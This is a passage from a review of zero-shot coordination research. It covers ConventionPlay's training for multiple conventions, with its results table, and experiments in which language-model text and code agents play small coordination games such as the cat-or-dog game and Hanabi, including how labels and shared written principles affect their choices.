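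Agents can also learn human conventions from records of people's games. One such agent, piKL3, reportedly achieved some of the best results with people, but Siu and colleagues could not include it in their study because its developers had not released it. They warn that records of people playing together do not show how someone plays after losing trust in a machine. The same limitation applies to the human-imitating programs that researchers have used as test partners for off-belief learning and k-level reasoning.

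### Training for many conventions

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) consider other-play unrealistic for play with people, who often settle on a convention because of their background or earlier games, even when the rules single out a different option. They instead train an agent to find out which conventions its partner knows.

Earlier methods trained one agent to play with a varied population of partners, each with its own fixed convention. The agent learns to follow whatever its partner does. If the partner can also adapt, the two may settle on a poor convention even when both could play a better one, or each may wait for the other to begin.

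ConventionPlay trains agents in three stages:

1. It trains a population by self-play and pairs the agents in every combination. Agents with similar results against the same partners count as following the same convention.
2. It trains a second population, in which each agent learns to adapt to some of the conventions but not to all of them.
3. It trains the final agent to play with both populations.

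The final agent learns to try a better convention for a few rounds before giving way, which can raise the total score. Suppose a game has 20 rounds and your partner starts with a convention that scores 5 points per round. Following it for the whole game scores 100. You could instead spend three rounds trying a convention that scores 10 per round, getting nothing until your partner switches or you give up. The remaining 17 rounds then score 170 if your partner switches and 85 if not, so the attempt raises your expected score if the chance of a switch is above about 18 per cent. In a five-round game, the attempt would lower your score even if your partner switched.

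Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the first, two players try to choose the same action in each of 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third, they divide the work of building an object. The table shows the results when every convention had a different value. Scores are normalised, and the comparison column gives the best of the seven other methods or variants for each row.

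| Game | Partners | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | One fixed convention | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching actions | Several conventions | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Landmarks | One fixed convention | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Landmarks | Several conventions | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object | One fixed convention | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Building an object | Several conventions | 53.7 | 14.5 |

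ConventionPlay's advantage is largest in the building game, where agents trained by other methods often waited for an adaptable partner to commit first. In the matching game, ConventionPlay agents spent three to six rounds testing a partner that could not adapt, while most other agents adopted that partner's convention within three.

The paper summarises its results as a gain of 10 to 50 per cent with adaptable partners and a loss of at most 5 per cent with fixed ones. But the loss with fixed partners was larger in one version of the building game, where some conventions were equally good. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, while the best other method scored 81.3.

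Sriraman and colleagues tested their method only with trained agents and simple programs, not people. They also left other-play out of the comparison, so they have no direct evidence for their criticism of it. Their method needs repeated interaction and a manageable number of conventions. In the single-round cat-or-dog game, an agent has no time to test its partner. In Hanabi, colour hints alone allow thousands of codes, far too many to try in one game.

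### Agents built on language models

Companies train their language models separately, so pairing models from different companies is much like zero-shot coordination, where partners have not trained together. Hayler and colleagues tested such models on nine small games, including the cat-or-dog game, a narrow tunnel where one of two agents has to let the other pass, and a ten-round signalling game in which players can develop a code as they go.

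The researchers tested text agents, which read a description of the game and choose one action at a time, and code agents, which write a program in advance that specifies how every player should act. In the instructions, they explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score.

#### How labels affected their choices

In the cat-or-dog game, where removing the barrier is the best choice with a stranger, each text agent chose a move 100 times from the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so their partners could not infer the animal from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the barrier.

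Newer models and more reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The models' choices also changed with the wording of the description. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the barrier more often. Qwen3-14B became more likely to take the safe reward of 1, especially when the description was in German. The payoffs were the same in every version, so an agent that reasoned only from the rules would have made the same choice each time.

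Code agents often tried to agree on a code by ordering the options. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant a cat. Alphabetical order would also put "off" first, and in German it would put the dog (*Hund*) before the cat (*Katze*).

The models explained their codes as the natural choice, so Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy. If a model consistently found the same code natural, it could now use the light to earn 10 points. Instead, performance got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals.

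#### When labels help

Labels can let language models coordinate where other-play would have to accept a lower score. One version of Tiny Hanabi, a small signalling game, had two equally good codes and a safe option. Code agents almost always chose the code that matched letters and numbers in their usual order, and their cross-play scores were nearly perfect. In the original version, a different code scores higher than the one in the usual order. Some programs chose the higher-scoring code and others kept to the usual order, so cross-play scores were lower.

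When one lever had a slightly higher reward of 1.01 and a big red arrow marked a different lever, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one marked by the arrow in all six runs. Either choice would have been reasonable if both partners had made it.

In the guessing game of Ma and colleagues, where a clue can resemble its target, text agents also did about as well as people and used the same strategies. Code agents did poorly because they tended to sort the cards or refer to the cards' positions.

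#### Shared instructions

Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents the same written principles. In the first version, agents had to avoid any signaling code that had an equivalent alternative, and any division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. This is close to the idea behind other-play, but designers do not have to list the symmetries. It also fits Treutlein and colleagues' proposal that designers should share general ideas but not software code.

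With these instructions, agents in the cat-or-dog game consistently removed the barrier. Without them, text agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 often failed in seven of the nine games. The instructions reduced failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. For code agents, the instructions narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games.

The instructions could also make agents too cautious. In the ten-round signalling game, agents with the instructions repeatedly chose to reveal the answer, which earns 5 points each time, or 50 over ten rounds. Guessing in the first round could win or lose 10 points, but the result would show both players what the signal had meant. If they kept to that meaning, they could earn 90 points in the other nine rounds, for a total of 80 or 100.

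The researchers also had a language model write and improve the instructions, using two of the games as tests. The resulting instructions were about a third as long as the hand-written ones and told agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations. They improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results as a text agent more than the hand-written ones did. Code agents based on different models also coordinated slightly better with each other.

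Most tests of text agents paired a model with itself because of cost. The researchers paired different companies' models mainly in the cat-or-dog game, the guessing game and a small version of Hanabi. Many of the Hanabi failures happened because one player assumed its partner would hint only at cards worth playing, but the partner had no such rule.

Hayler and colleagues cite another recent study, in which the strongest language models averaged about 15 points in full Hanabi when paired with each other, even with a program to help them make deductions. Experienced people score over 20, and the best specialised agents score over 24 in cross-play. The real difference is probably larger, because the language models kept their points after losing all their lives.
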